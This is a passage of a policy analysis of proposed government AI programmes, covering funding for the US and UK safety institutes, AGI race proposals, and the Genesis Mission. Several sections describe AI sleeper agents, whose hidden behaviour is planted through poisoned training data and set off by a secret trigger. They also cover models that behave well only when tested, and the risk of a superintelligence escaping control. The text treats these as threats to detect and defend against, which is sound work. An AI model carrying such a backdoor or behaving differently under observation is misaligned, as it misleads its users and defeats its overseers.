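Results from an unusually expensive model may not apply to the models companies sell a few years later. By then, developers will probably have found cheaper ways to reach the same ability, and a system trained with those methods may fail in different ways. Hammond wanted officials to lower the computing threshold when such discoveries happened, but he did not discuss how they would affect the project's findings.

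He did notice a related problem with interpretability. OpenAI had used the much stronger GPT-4 to interpret GPT-2, but, as he put it, "we obviously can't wait for GPT-8 before deploying GPT-6". A government project with the strongest model could use it to examine companies' weaker models, but would have no stronger model to examine its own.

General methods are more likely to transfer to new models than facts about a particular model. A method for finding hidden behaviour might work on many systems, while a list of one model's hidden behaviours would soon be out of date. The project could test this by developing a method on one generation of models and trying it unchanged on the next.

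### Smaller projects with definite budgets

Later proposals kept parts of Hammond's plan but mostly dropped the idea of building the strongest model. The Institute for Progress suggested a $250 million pilot to deal with "AI sleeper agents", models with a hidden behaviour triggered by a secret phrase or an accidental condition. The 2024 experiment showed that such a model was possible. A hostile state might create one by planting text that a company later uses as training data. The model could then give a military user bad advice whenever a certain city came up.

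In the pilot, a red team of researchers would try to tamper with models at various stages of development, and a blue team would try to detect and remove the changes. IARPA, an intelligence research agency, already has a programme on this problem called TrojAI, but the think tank considers it too small and too distant from the leading companies.

A new AI Security Office would run the pilot under the defence and commerce departments. It would have fewer than 200 full-time staff and spend about 80% of its money on outside laboratories and companies. Three senior officials would meet quarterly to approve new projects and budget changes. If the pilot did well, Congress could expand it into a multi-billion-dollar programme covering the rest of AI development, including hardware.

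Like the atomic bomb programme, the project would start with cheap research before any large commitment. The brief promises that the larger programme would "conclusively" deal with sleeper agents, but admits that researchers don't agree on which directions are likely to lead to a solution. It is also vague about where the first $250 million would come from. The two departments could create the office by agreement, but they would still need an appropriation or existing money they were free to move.

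The Federation of American Scientists, a policy organisation that Manhattan Project scientists helped to found, proposed enlarging the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) into a body called CAISI+, with a technical staff of 80 to 150. It would cost $155 million to $275 million to set up and $67 million to $155 million a year to run, or about $0.5 billion to $1.05 billion over five years.

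CAISI+ would also have an air-gapped facility, but a far smaller one than Hammond's, because testing a finished model takes much less computing than training one. The memo cites estimates that officials could check a company's models with 128 to 512 advanced processors, at most about a four-hundredth of xAI's cluster. The centre would study what companies had already built, so it would create less new danger than Hammond's project but could give less warning.

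Its director could warn the President directly about an urgent threat. Unlike Hammond, the federation left for later the question of whether the centre would need power to demand access to models. It asked the White House to examine existing laws such as the Defense Production Act, which the government had used to speed up vaccine supplies.

Kraprayoon, also writing for the federation, proposed that companies voluntarily lend models and computing resources to a research consortium led by DARPA and the National Science Foundation. In return, they would get publicly funded research on their problems and full rights to use the results commercially. Another $40 million a year would fund a fellowship for young researchers, including small grants that some of the fellows would award. The consortium would probably be easier to arrange than a forced joint venture, but companies could withhold the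 models that worried them most.

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to help develop ways to "pace" AI development. They feared that AI would soon automate AI research and make progress too fast to control. Fist and colleagues responded on 6 August with their 23 recommendations. They chose measures that would be worth having even if this acceleration never came.

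Some of the 23 proposals would make it easier to see what companies are doing, for example by placing CAISI staff inside them and requiring them to report incidents. Others cover technology for checking whether a data centre complies with an agreement, security guidelines for model weights, and defences against cyberattacks and biological threats. CAISI could also subsidise computing for the companies' own alignment teams. None of the proposals would have the government train a more powerful model.

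Some of Hammond's ideas remain in the list. CAISI would write guidelines with thresholds, as in his tiers, and if one were crossed, officials would consider moving researchers and computing from automated AI research to safety or ordinary products. The guidelines would not be binding, so a company could ignore them if it expected to win by doing so, unless Congress or the White House gave them legal force.

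### What governments pay for

The United States spends very little on its own centre, CAISI. The official explanation of the spending agreement for the 2026 fiscal year, quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce Justice and Science Bill*, directs at least $55 million to AI research at CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), including "up to" $10 million for the centre. The rest pays for NIST's wider work on AI, only some of which concerns safety.

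The administration has asked to raise the centre's funding from $11 million to $28 million in the 2027 fiscal year, according to *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026). Part of the increase would pay for promoting American AI abroad rather than for safety. The House bill would cut NIST's laboratory budget by about 14%, which might make it harder to find the extra money. In *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), members of the House urged the appropriators to fund NIST's AI work fully.

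Congress has also considered making the centre permanent. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that in June a House committee approved a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte to do this. According to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026), legislation he co-wrote would provide $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029. It had not passed by 24 November, and the centre would still need a matching appropriation.

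The amounts for the American centre vary widely:

| Source | Amount per year | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 appropriation | up to $10 million | In force |
| President's request for 2027 | $28 million | Request |
| America First Policy Institute | $50–100 million | Proposal |
| Federation of American Scientists | $67–155 million, plus setup | Proposal |
| Institute for Progress | at least $84 million | Proposal |
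| Obernolte's legislation | $100 million | Not passed |

Besides its money problems, the centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), has no permanent leader. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that one director lasted only days in April and his replacement only a few months. By August the centre had stopped publishing its findings on how safely AI systems performed. Outside researchers can therefore learn little from its tests and cannot check whether politics has influenced the results.

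That worry grew in October, when CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Some people told the Associated Press that the move might bring the centre more attention and money. But losing three senior people would leave a very small organisation with fewer experts.

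Britain spends much more. The Associated Press put the American centre's $10 million at about an eighth of the UK AI Security Institute's yearly budget, which implies roughly $80 million. In October 2026 the British government announced another £120 million for the institute, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The announcement gives no period for the money, but the sum exceeds what the American centre would receive in ten years at its current funding.

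The institute tests advanced models and does its own research. The same package included £165 million for biosecurity and £130 million for two cyber defence programmes. Of the biosecurity money, £100 million is for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats. Britain is funding AI safety, biodefence and cybersecurity together, but as separate programmes.

The institute also leads the Alignment Project, a fund for alignment research launched in July 2025. Tech.eu's *UK’s AISI launches coalition to protect against advanced AI* (2025) describes grants of up to £1 million, venture funding, and £5 million in computing credits from Amazon. By February 2026 the fund had £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The first round supported 60 projects in eight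 countries, with an average of about £450,000 each, and the government planned a second round.

OpenAI's share is about a fifth of the fund. Companies ought to help pay for making their products safe, but researchers who hope for more of their money may be reluctant to criticise them. The whole fund is less than a fifth of Hammond's upper estimate for training GPT-4. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, called alignment "one of the most urgent and under-resourced challenges of our time", though that doesn't establish whether the field could use billions.

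The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), Britain's counterpart to DARPA, is a partner in the Alignment Project and has its own programme, Safeguarded AI, for which it announced £59 million in 2024. The original plan was to develop AI systems that come with a mathematical proof that their actions stay within agreed limits. This aim is much narrower than aligning every AI system, but easier to check.

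### Measuring success without an agreed test

Proof is attractive because ordinary testing can't rule out rare failures, which add up when many people use a model. If a model has a true failure rate of $p$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ tests that resemble real use is $(1-p)^n$, which is still 5% when $p$ is about $3/n$. After 10,000 tests without a failure, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 3 in 10,000, or 300 failures a day if people used the model a million times daily.

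Hidden triggers make this much worse because ordinary use almost never sets them off. If the trigger is a particular sequence of three words from a list of 10,000, there are $10^{12}$ possibilities, so a million random attempts would have only a one-in-a-million chance of finding it. A model that can detect tests poses a similar problem, since it might behave well only during them.

Interpretability could help researchers look for the cause of bad behaviour without triggering it, but experts disagree about how far to trust it. In April 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay arguing that interpretability research was urgent. The next month the head of interpretability research at Google DeepMind argued that it would not reliably find deceptive AI.

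A mathematical proof avoids the problem of sampling, but it relies on a description of the part of the world in which the system acts and a definition of harm there, either of which could be wrong. Writing these may be practical for a system that balances an electricity grid. For a general assistant that writes code and advises people, nobody knows how to write a complete description, and a proof based on an incomplete one could be correct without making the system safe.

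A billion-dollar prize for solving alignment has the same difficulty, because the judges would need a test for alignment before they could award it. They might have to wait for years of safe use, and even then a more powerful model might behave differently. DARPA's software contest avoided this problem because the organisers had planted the flaws themselves.

The Institute for Progress's pilot could borrow that method. The red team would plant hidden behaviours in some models and leave others clean, and the blue team would try to identify which were which. Independent judges could then count both missed behaviours and false alarms. The think tank's own, less exact criteria are the quality of the pilot's analyses and of a forecasting exercise, the success of attempts to corrupt training data, and the value of a planned test exercise. The red team could meet one of those criteria by corrupting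 models, even if the blue team found no defence.

Detecting planted behaviour is only part of alignment. During training, a model may develop a harmful tendency that nobody intended and that looks nothing like the ones the red team planted. Researchers could make the contest harder by changing how they train the bad models and keeping some training methods secret from the people who develop the detectors.

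The Federation of American Scientists' plan would have GAO review the centre after three years, alongside a separate scientific study by the National Academies. Reviewers could determine whether the centre had tested the models it was supposed to and whether its warnings were accurate. They would find it much harder to tell whether a year without a serious incident was due to better alignment, better containment or luck.

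Containment is easier to test than alignment. Before any dangerous model arrived at a secure facility, the government could hire independent experts to try to break in or get data out. The Institute for Progress cites Eligible Receiver, a 1997 exercise in which a US government team probed military and civilian networks and found serious weaknesses. A project like Hammond's could delay its first large training run until it had passed such an exercise.

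## Proposals for a government race to AGI, and the case against them

Hammond wanted the government to build powerful AI so that researchers could learn early how it fails. Two better-known proposals from 2024 instead aimed for the United States to reach AGI before China.

### The commission's recommendation

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) put a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI first among its 32 recommendations to Congress. All 12 commissioners voted to approve USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), which names two specific measures.

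One is broad authority for the executive branch to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies, and money to pay for them. A company that needs years to build a data centre takes less risk if the government has committed for more than one budget year.

The other is a "DX rating", the higher of two priority levels that the government uses to get scarce supplies for defence. Suppliers must fill DX orders before any others, so the rating would help AI companies in roughly the way Groves's priority rating helped the atomic bomb project. The commission wanted it for "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem", which could mean anything from processors to electrical transformers. If so many goods had top priority, suppliers could no longer use the rating to decide which order to fill first. Other buyers might also wait much longer, as makers of other medicines apparently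 did during Warp Speed.

The commission gave no specific funding plan, as Digital Watch's *Congressional panel pushes for AI investment to counter China* noted. The recommendation also has no deadline and does not mention how anyone would control AGI after acquiring it. The commission defines AGI as AI that is "as good as or better than" people across all cognitive domains, but adds that it would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, so it is unclear whether a system that only matched people would meet the goal.

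### What the commission knew about China

One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that China was "racing towards AGI". In *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, the journalist Garrison Lovely found no evidence for this claim in the commission's 793-page report, which mentioned AGI only where it recommended the programme.

USCC's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), the chapter behind the recommendation, contains the evidence the commission did give. In 2017 China announced a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, and by one estimate its state-led investment in semiconductors since 2014 had passed $150 billion. China was also developing AI for military use. But the commission found that the United States was ahead in advanced chips, total computing power and AI models. Chinese companies were about five years behind in mass-producing the most advanced processors.

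These facts show that China wanted to lead in AI, which is a weaker claim than Helberg's. Lovely compares the recommendation to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians wrongly warned that the Soviet Union was ahead in long-range missiles. He accepts that China might be racing. The commission also received classified briefings, so it may have had evidence even though its public report gives none.

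Luong (2026), a member of the commission's staff, later described a different kind of competition in *Two Loops*. China's official term, "general AI", refers to broadly capable systems that raise productivity, especially in manufacturing, whether or not they rival human thinking. China has concentrated on spreading AI through its economy, mostly with models whose weights anyone can download. Luong leaves open whether China prefers this approach or adopted it because American export controls limit its access to chips.

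Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google together spent at least $350 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, while China's major cloud companies spent less than $40 billion, although another estimate put China's total at up to $98 billion. The largest American training run in Luong's comparison used about 33 times as much computation as the largest Chinese one. Yet in January 2026 a Chinese model, Kimi K2.5, matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on one index of capabilities at a quarter of the price.

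This weakens the case for a race. China may be pursuing a different goal, and if its companies can come close to matching American ones with so much less computing power, an expensive American lead may not last long.

### Aschenbrenner's forecast

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published his argument five months before the commission's report. In *The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), he predicted that some form of government AGI project would exist by 2027 or 2028. He said he was mainly describing what would happen, although he also thought a government project was the only sane option.

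He expected AI to improve in visible leaps until scientists, executives and officials agreed that AGI was close, as physicists gradually came to agree about the bomb. He thought a frightening demonstration, such as AI hacking critical systems by itself, would help convince Washington in 2026 or 2027. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face fits this part of the forecast fairly well, though the target was a company and experts still disagree about how close AGI is.

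His next premise is that superintelligence would decide wars. He thinks a lead of a few months could be enough, and that the whole American arsenal would probably be obsolete by the early 2030s. Events in 2026 have not tested this. Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, reject the idea of AGI as a "wonder weapon" and expect it to be more like a general-purpose technology, which would most benefit the country that applied it most widely. The rest of the argument depends heavily on which view is right, because a government has much less reason to take over a technology that spreads gradually than one that would let a rival disarm it.

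Aschenbrenner also argued that no private company could keep its models from Chinese spies without help from American intelligence agencies. In June 2024 he predicted that key AGI breakthroughs would leak to China within 12 to 24 months, according to Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024). That period has passed, but outsiders can hardly check the prediction because successful espionage usually stays secret. Luong credits much of China's progress to its own research, open publication and state support. If she is right, tighter security at American laboratories would protect less than Aschenbrenner supposed.

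He thought it absurd to let the head of a start-up command something as powerful as a nuclear arsenal, or to expect competing companies to slow down for safety. He also thought regulation would be too slow for decisions that might change weekly. The 2026 incidents support his doubts about the companies, but give less reason to trust the government, which in one case wanted looser limits than the company did. According to War on the Rocks, Anthropic lost a Defense Department contract over its concerns about the use of its models for autonomous weapons and surveillance. The department then labelled the company a "supply chain risk", which the courts found unlawful.

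Finally, he expected the government to act late and then on an enormous scale. He compared this to March 2020, when Congress within weeks approved pandemic spending worth more than 10% of GDP. He predicted that the leading laboratories would more or less voluntarily merge into a joint venture, which would work with the Pentagon much as Boeing does. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars.

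None of that has happened as of late 2026. The White House has set up a Super Intelligence Force, but the force began by commissioning a report. Aschenbrenner could still be right, since his dates run to 2028. But the pandemic response is a poor guide to how quickly it could happen, because much of the 2020 money went to households and businesses as payments and loans. Merging several rival companies would require new contracts or laws, a management structure and a secure building.

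### What a share of GDP would buy

*How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025), published in July 2025 by the research institute Epoch AI, estimates how much computing power such a project could gather. It assumes that the government would pool the private sector's AI computing and spend the same share of GDP as the Manhattan Project or Apollo did at its peak. It puts that share at 0.4% ($122 billion a year) for the Manhattan Project and 0.8% ($244 billion) for Apollo.

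Their figure for Apollo is too high. It covers all of NASA, not just the moon programme, and even NASA's budget peaked at only about 0.6% of GDP, by the Congressional Research Service's figures.

Their main calculation uses the larger budget for three years:

$$0.8 \times (1 + 1.3 + 1.3^2) \times (2.44 \times 10^{11}) \times (2.2 \times 10^{10}) \times (8.64 \times 10^{6}) \times 0.4 \times 2 \approx 1.2 \times 10^{29}$$

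The project spends 80% of its money on hardware. In the first year, each dollar buys processors that can do $2.2 \times 10^{10}$ arithmetic operations per second, and this figure grows by 30% a year. The processors then train one model for 100 days, or $8.64 \times 10^6$ seconds, at 40% of their maximum speed. The final factor of 2 is there because the processors can work twice as fast with less precise numbers.

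The answer is $1.2 \times 10^{29}$ operations, about 5,700 times Epoch's estimate for GPT-4. The Manhattan Project's share of GDP would buy half as much computation. Berg and Ho also made an estimate from projected Nvidia sales of AI processors in the United States, which gave $3 \times 10^{29}$. Their headline figure of $2 \times 10^{29}$ lies between this estimate and the first one. It is about 10,000 times GPT-4's total and 500 times that of the largest model when they wrote.

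Government money would contribute less to such a project than the name "Manhattan Project" suggests. Epoch found that $244 billion a year was roughly what companies were already on course to spend, and the four companies in Luong's comparison spent more than that in 2025. Pooling existing computing power under one organisation would give the largest project four or five times as much as before and bring progress forward by about a year, half of the two years Epoch expected from the whole programme. But companies use many of the processors involved to serve customers, who would lose much of that service if the government took the processors for 100 days.

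Electricity might be a bigger obstacle than Epoch thought. Epoch estimated that the equivalent of 27 million of Nvidia's H100 processors would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City's average use, and that new gas-fired plants could supply it by 2027. The calculation appears to assume that processors running at 40% of their maximum speed use only 40% of their maximum power. They often use much more, because they still draw power while waiting for data. Without that assumption, the project could need as much as 18 gigawatts.

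Epoch expected the training run by the end of 2027, but its calculation includes three years of spending, and no such programme began in 2025. Berg and Ho also warn that a war over Taiwan could cut off the supply of chips, and that huge training runs require slow preparatory experiments that extra money cannot easily speed up. They do not claim that the resulting model would be AGI.

### Sabotage by rivals

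A project this large would be difficult to hide. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that China would respond if the United States started building something that could end China's independence. They expected rivals to begin with spying, then move to covert sabotage of training runs, then to open cyberattacks and possibly physical attacks on data centres.

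Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang called this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Countries deter a rival from finishing its AI project by threatening to sabotage it first, whereas nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack. They thought the threat of sabotage could keep the peace if each side knew that a bid for dominance would fail.

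This would require rivals to recognise when a project was getting dangerously close to superintelligence. They can count missiles from satellite photographs, but a large data centre looks much the same whether it is training a superintelligence or serving a chatbot. An attack might only delay the project, and the country it hit might retaliate. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites critics such as David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who identified changes the scheme would need before it could deter anyone. It also warns that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to become a war. That war could also stop the race, since almost all advanced AI chips come from Taiwan.

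The risk of sabotage is a good argument against a project that openly seeks dominance, even if the deterrence scheme does not work. The risk is worse if deterrence fails, because one side may then go ahead with its project and the other may attack.

### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024) developed this into a more general argument in *The Manhattan Trap*. They accepted, without trying to prove, the assumptions that lead people to favour a race, including that superintelligence is near and would be powerful. They argued that these same assumptions imply that racing is extremely dangerous.

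One assumption is that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage. For that, the technology would have to improve too suddenly for rivals to keep pace, and it would have to defeat their ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. The other assumption is that governments understand this and care above all about their own survival. Katzke and Futerman see three dangers.

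- War could begin before anyone finished. A rival that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent might decide that a limited attack on data centres or chip factories was less risky than waiting.
- The winner could lose control of its system. A sudden leap in ability would leave little time to develop methods of control, and a system able to defeat China's armed forces could presumably also defeat America's.
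- A controlled system could end democracy in the country that built it, because the few people in charge would have the same overwhelming advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies.

An American project could avoid provoking an attack if China did not understand the importance of superintelligence, but then there would be no Chinese project to race against. The American project could also try to stay secret, but this is hard for something that needs so much electricity and so many chips. Finally, China might not attack if it thought it had a good chance of winning, but this would require a close race in which neither side could slow down for safety without risking defeat.

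Better security does not solve the problem. If Chinese spies can steal the results, the project gives China the technology as well, but if they can't, China has more reason to attack. Moving everything to one secure site, as Aschenbrenner suggested, would make an attack easier.

The argument about war is persuasive if the assumptions hold, but attacking a nuclear power would still be a desperate gamble. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game in which countries falling behind regularly turned to direct military conflict. Players in a game risk nothing by starting a war, so this is weak evidence about what governments would do.

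### If a rival arrives first

The usual reply is that if the United States holds back, China will win. Katzke and Futerman themselves give an example in which racing is the rational choice. In it, American leaders see a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence they build, and a 20% chance that China will build one if they don't, an outcome they consider just as bad. They would therefore choose to build it.

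The example leaves out the chance that an American project causes a war. It also treats China's 20% as fixed, although China may be more likely to race if the United States does. An agreement that both sides could verify might bring the figure below 10%, which would make restraint the better choice.

Katzke and Futerman therefore describe the situation as a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers restraint as long as the other also holds back. They illustrate it with made-up payoffs, shown here with the American payoff first:

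| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| The United States holds back | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| The United States races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If American leaders think China will hold back with probability $q$, holding back is worth $10q$ to them on average and racing is worth $2q + (1-q)$, or $1+q$. Holding back is better if $q$ is above 1/9, or about 11%. If mutual restraint were worth 3 instead of 10, $q$ would have to be above 50%. If it were worth less than 2, the two countries would be in a prisoner's dilemma, where racing is better for each whatever the other does.

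The main disagreement is therefore about how bad it would be to win. People who expect the winner to control its superintelligence and use it well will value winning more than mutual restraint, while those who expect war, loss of control or dictatorship will not. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also uses a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence.

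Aschenbrenner also argued that a country with a clear lead could use some of it for safety, for instance by delaying a training run for three months, whereas companies in a close race could not. It could offer to share the benefits with countries that gave up their own projects. This plan is reasonable if the lead is real and rivals accept it peacefully. But the larger the lead, the more reason China would have to attack before it lost the chance.

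Verification is a weak point in the case for restraint. Katzke and Futerman say that inspectors could easily distinguish a superintelligence project from civilian AI. That would be true of a separate military programme at a remote site, but much less so of companies that use the same data centres and methods to train more capable models and sell them to the public.

### Where the nuclear analogy fails

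The Manhattan Project is a popular model partly because people already compare AI to nuclear weapons. In February 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". War on the Rocks examined this comparison in 2026 and found two important differences.

The first concerns command. Only the president can order the use of American nuclear weapons, and the heads of AI companies can similarly decide on their own to release models that might harm millions of people. But voters elect the president, Congress can impeach him, and officers can refuse an illegal order, while company executives answer mainly to investors.

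The other difference is surety, the nuclear planners' term for keeping weapons safe, secure and under control. Governments guard their warheads and try never to use them, while AI companies make money by getting as many people as possible to use their models. War on the Rocks calls for oversight and regulation of every developer, and for more time for the government to deal with the risks.

Aschenbrenner also objects to executives having this power, but he would transfer it to the state. That would put the project under elected leaders, but it might also recreate the arrangement that many Americans dislike in nuclear policy, in which one person can make a catastrophic decision alone. Surety would improve if the government tightly restricted access to its models, but then few people would benefit from them, and foreign companies could still release their own.

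### Apollo and Warp Speed as models

Chessen and Martell want a national programme modelled on Apollo, not a secret military project, which they argue would frighten both China and the American public. They note that nuclear power caused only 11 deaths in the United States in 70 years, yet lost public trust partly because people associated it with the bomb. They also think China might win a race decided only by construction, since it adds five times as much electricity generation each year as the United States.

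Their programme would be public and civilian, with seven objectives: spreading AI through society, developing useful civilian applications, funding research that companies neglect, improving safety and security, building shared data resources, expanding energy production, and conducting diplomacy with China. They do not propose a budget, though they say Apollo's peak share of GDP would be about $100 billion a year today. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* notes that this is roughly the yearly investment committed to Stargate, a single private data centre project.

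Most of these objectives are sensible, and several would be useful even if AGI never arrived. But together they look more like the 1970s energy programmes than Apollo, because no single event would show that AI had spread widely enough or benefited enough people. Apollo was also a race against the Soviet Union, so using its name may not reassure China much.

A partnership modelled on Operation Warp Speed would be narrower. Companies would keep their own laboratories and compete, while the government would give them contracts, priority supplies and help with construction in return for some access and control. The commission's two measures are already closer to this model than to the Manhattan Project, in which the government owned the plants and the product.

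Warp Speed had a clear product and a regulator that could approve it, but there is no agreed test for whether AGI is safe. AI companies already attract hundreds of billions of dollars, so they also need public money less than vaccine developers did. Public contracts would be more useful if they paid for things ordinary customers don't demand, such as data centres that can resist foreign spies.

### Seven safety features

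The government might choose a fully centralised project anyway. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, takes no position on whether it should, but considers how to make one less dangerous. Her starting point is that the leaders must keep checking how difficult alignment is, remain willing to abandon the race, and plan what they would do with AGI before they have it. Drawing partly on interviews with experts, she proposes seven features:

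1. Technical staff would report dangerous abilities quickly, through protected channels.
2. The project would pause if a model crossed an agreed risk threshold, and would need positive evidence of safety before each new stage.
3. A board of technical experts would have legal power to approve or reject major decisions, such as training a new model.
4. Internal auditors would check how managers handled risks, and a separate team would estimate the chance of catastrophe.
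5. A geopolitics division would follow rivals' progress and prepare for events such as a threatened attack or the theft of a model.
6. Researchers would develop ways to verify an international agreement, perhaps using controls built into chips.
7. The board would limit what AI systems could do by themselves when they helped with the research.

The reporting rules are the most detailed. Staff would report at regular intervals, whenever a model showed an ability on a fixed list, and each time "effective compute", which combines computing power with improvements in method, grew by a certain factor. OpenAI's safety framework requires new tests at every doubling, Anthropic's at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's at every sixfold increase. If the project scaled up by a factor of 500, as in Epoch's estimate, OpenAI's rule would trigger eight reports, Anthropic's four and Google DeepMind's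 three. Sixfold intervals would leave long gaps in which a new ability could appear unnoticed.

For emergencies, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying CRITIC, a system that American agencies have used since 1959 to send urgent intelligence to the president. In its first year it reduced the delay from nine and a half hours to less than one hour. Faster warnings would help if a model was escaping or being stolen, but they would help less if leaders received bad news and continued because they feared losing the race.

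The board is meant to prevent that, and it would need an act of Congress to give its decisions legal force. Supporters of a race would probably resist it more than any other feature, since any pause might let a rival catch up. The Manhattan Project had no such body, and it continued after officials were fairly sure that Germany had no bomb. An independent board could have asked whether the original reason for hurrying still applied. In an AGI project, board members would need their own access to intelligence about China. Otherwise they would have to rely on a geopolitics division run by the people who wanted to keep going.

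## The Genesis Mission and the Super Intelligence Force

The American government has launched one programme that it compares to the Manhattan Project, though it has not started a project to build AGI. On 24 November 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14363, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), in which he called for a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The Genesis Mission is meant to speed up scientific research with AI. The order describes a race for dominance in AI but, unlike the commission's 2024 recommendation, does not mention AGI.

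### A platform and 26 challenges

The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025) gives the official aim as doubling the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade, which would require growth of about 7% a year. There is no agreed measure of scientific productivity, so it would be hard to tell whether the programme had succeeded. Darío Gil, the department's under secretary for science, who runs the mission, applies the aim to the full $1 trillion that the country spends on research and development each year, most of which is outside his control.

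The order's main technical project is an American Science and Security Platform. It would combine federal supercomputers, commercial cloud computing, scientific data, AI models for particular fields and robotic laboratories. A chemist could, for example, have an AI system propose new materials, simulate them on a supercomputer and send the best ones to a robot for testing. The order set these deadlines for the energy secretary, counted here from the day Trump signed it:

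| Deadline | Task |
|---|---|
| 23 January 2026 | Propose at least 20 scientific challenges |
| 22 February 2026 | Identify available computing resources |
| 24 March 2026 | Choose the first data and models, and plan how to add more |
| 22 July 2026 | Review the robotic laboratories |
| 21 August 2026 | "Seek to demonstrate" the platform on at least one challenge |
| 24 November 2026 | Report to the President |

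*DOE Prepares Scientific Challenges for Genesis Mission* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the department published 26 challenges on 12 February. They include faster delivery of fusion energy, better predictions of water supply and safeguards for nuclear materials. IFP objects that "the Manhattan Project had one goal, not 26", and wants the department to choose a few with measurable results. One challenge already aims for measurable results, which are to build nuclear reactors twice as fast and cut their operating costs by more than half. The list had grown to 33 challenges by late 2026, according to *Genesis Mission highlights research advancements*.

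There is a political reason for having so many. The department has 17 national laboratories, and IFP expects members of Congress to resist a programme that leaves out their own state. The department advertises that its research teams come from all 50 states. Spreading the work this widely may help it win votes for funding, but Groves did the opposite, putting most of his money into Oak Ridge and Hanford.

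Jamison (2026) reports in *The Genesis Mission* that about 40,000 people contribute expertise, including laboratory staff and private specialists. Partner companies include Microsoft, Google, AMD, Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia (Broadband Breakfast, *Trump Energy Official Believes Genesis Mission Will Unlock Rapid Scientific Discovery*, 2026). By July, at least 24 organisations had signed agreements with the department. They are expected to contribute computing, AI services or expertise in return for access to government data and facilities.

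### How much of the money was new

The order provided no money, and seven of its provisions depend on available appropriations. The $5 billion that federal agencies announced in July 2026 came from several existing budgets, including some for years that had not begun. AIP's *The Week of July 27, 2026* (2026), a newsletter from the American Institute of Physics, lists some of the contributions:

| Contributor | Amount | Status in July 2026 |
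|---|---|---|
| Energy Department, research awards | over $250 million | From its own budget |
| Defense Department, fiscal year 2026 | over $200 million | "On track" to be committed |
| Defense Department, fiscal year 2027 | over $1.3 billion | Congress had not finished the 2027 spending bills |
| NASA | over $100 million | An estimate for the next few years |
| Companies and other partners | over $800 million | May include services instead of cash |

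The federal contributions in this table add up to about $1.85 billion, less than two-fifths of the total agencies announced. About 70% of this federal money is defence funding for 2027. The partners' contributions are hard to value. Google's $40 million, for instance, is in AI use and cloud credits, which may cost Google much less to provide than it would charge a customer.

The Energy Department's own awards are easier to trace. *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape* (Zhang, 2025) reports that the department announced $320 million in December 2025, largely for its national laboratories. IFP says this was for developing the platform. UA.News' *US Department of Energy announces 12 AI grants worth $159 million* reports that by October 2026 the department had also made research awards worth $434 million. That total evidently leaves out the earlier $320 million, since the July and October rounds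 account for nearly all of the $434 million. Together the awards come to about $754 million, which would be only about 0.002% of GDP even if the department spent it all in one year.

IFP found that most of the money came from the department's regular appropriations. The clearest new money came from a 2025 budget law, which gave the department $150 million for civilian science with AI and $115 million for its nuclear weapons agency. Even if all $265 million went into these awards, about two-thirds of the total would still have come from elsewhere, probably mostly from the department's existing funds.

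Some people therefore worry that Genesis is taking money from other science. In *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, Zhang (2026) writes that Gil disputed reports that his office was diverting research funds. IFP notes that the challenges come largely from research already under way at the laboratories. If the awards partly continue that work, Genesis may take less from other research than critics fear, but it also adds less than the announcements suggest.

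In June 2026, the department and two Japanese ministries launched a $1 billion joint research effort (Potomac Officers Club). It covers robotic laboratories, fusion, biotechnology and other fields. Japan's share would be $500 million if the two countries split the cost equally. The $1 billion is the budget for this joint effort, not for the whole Genesis Mission.

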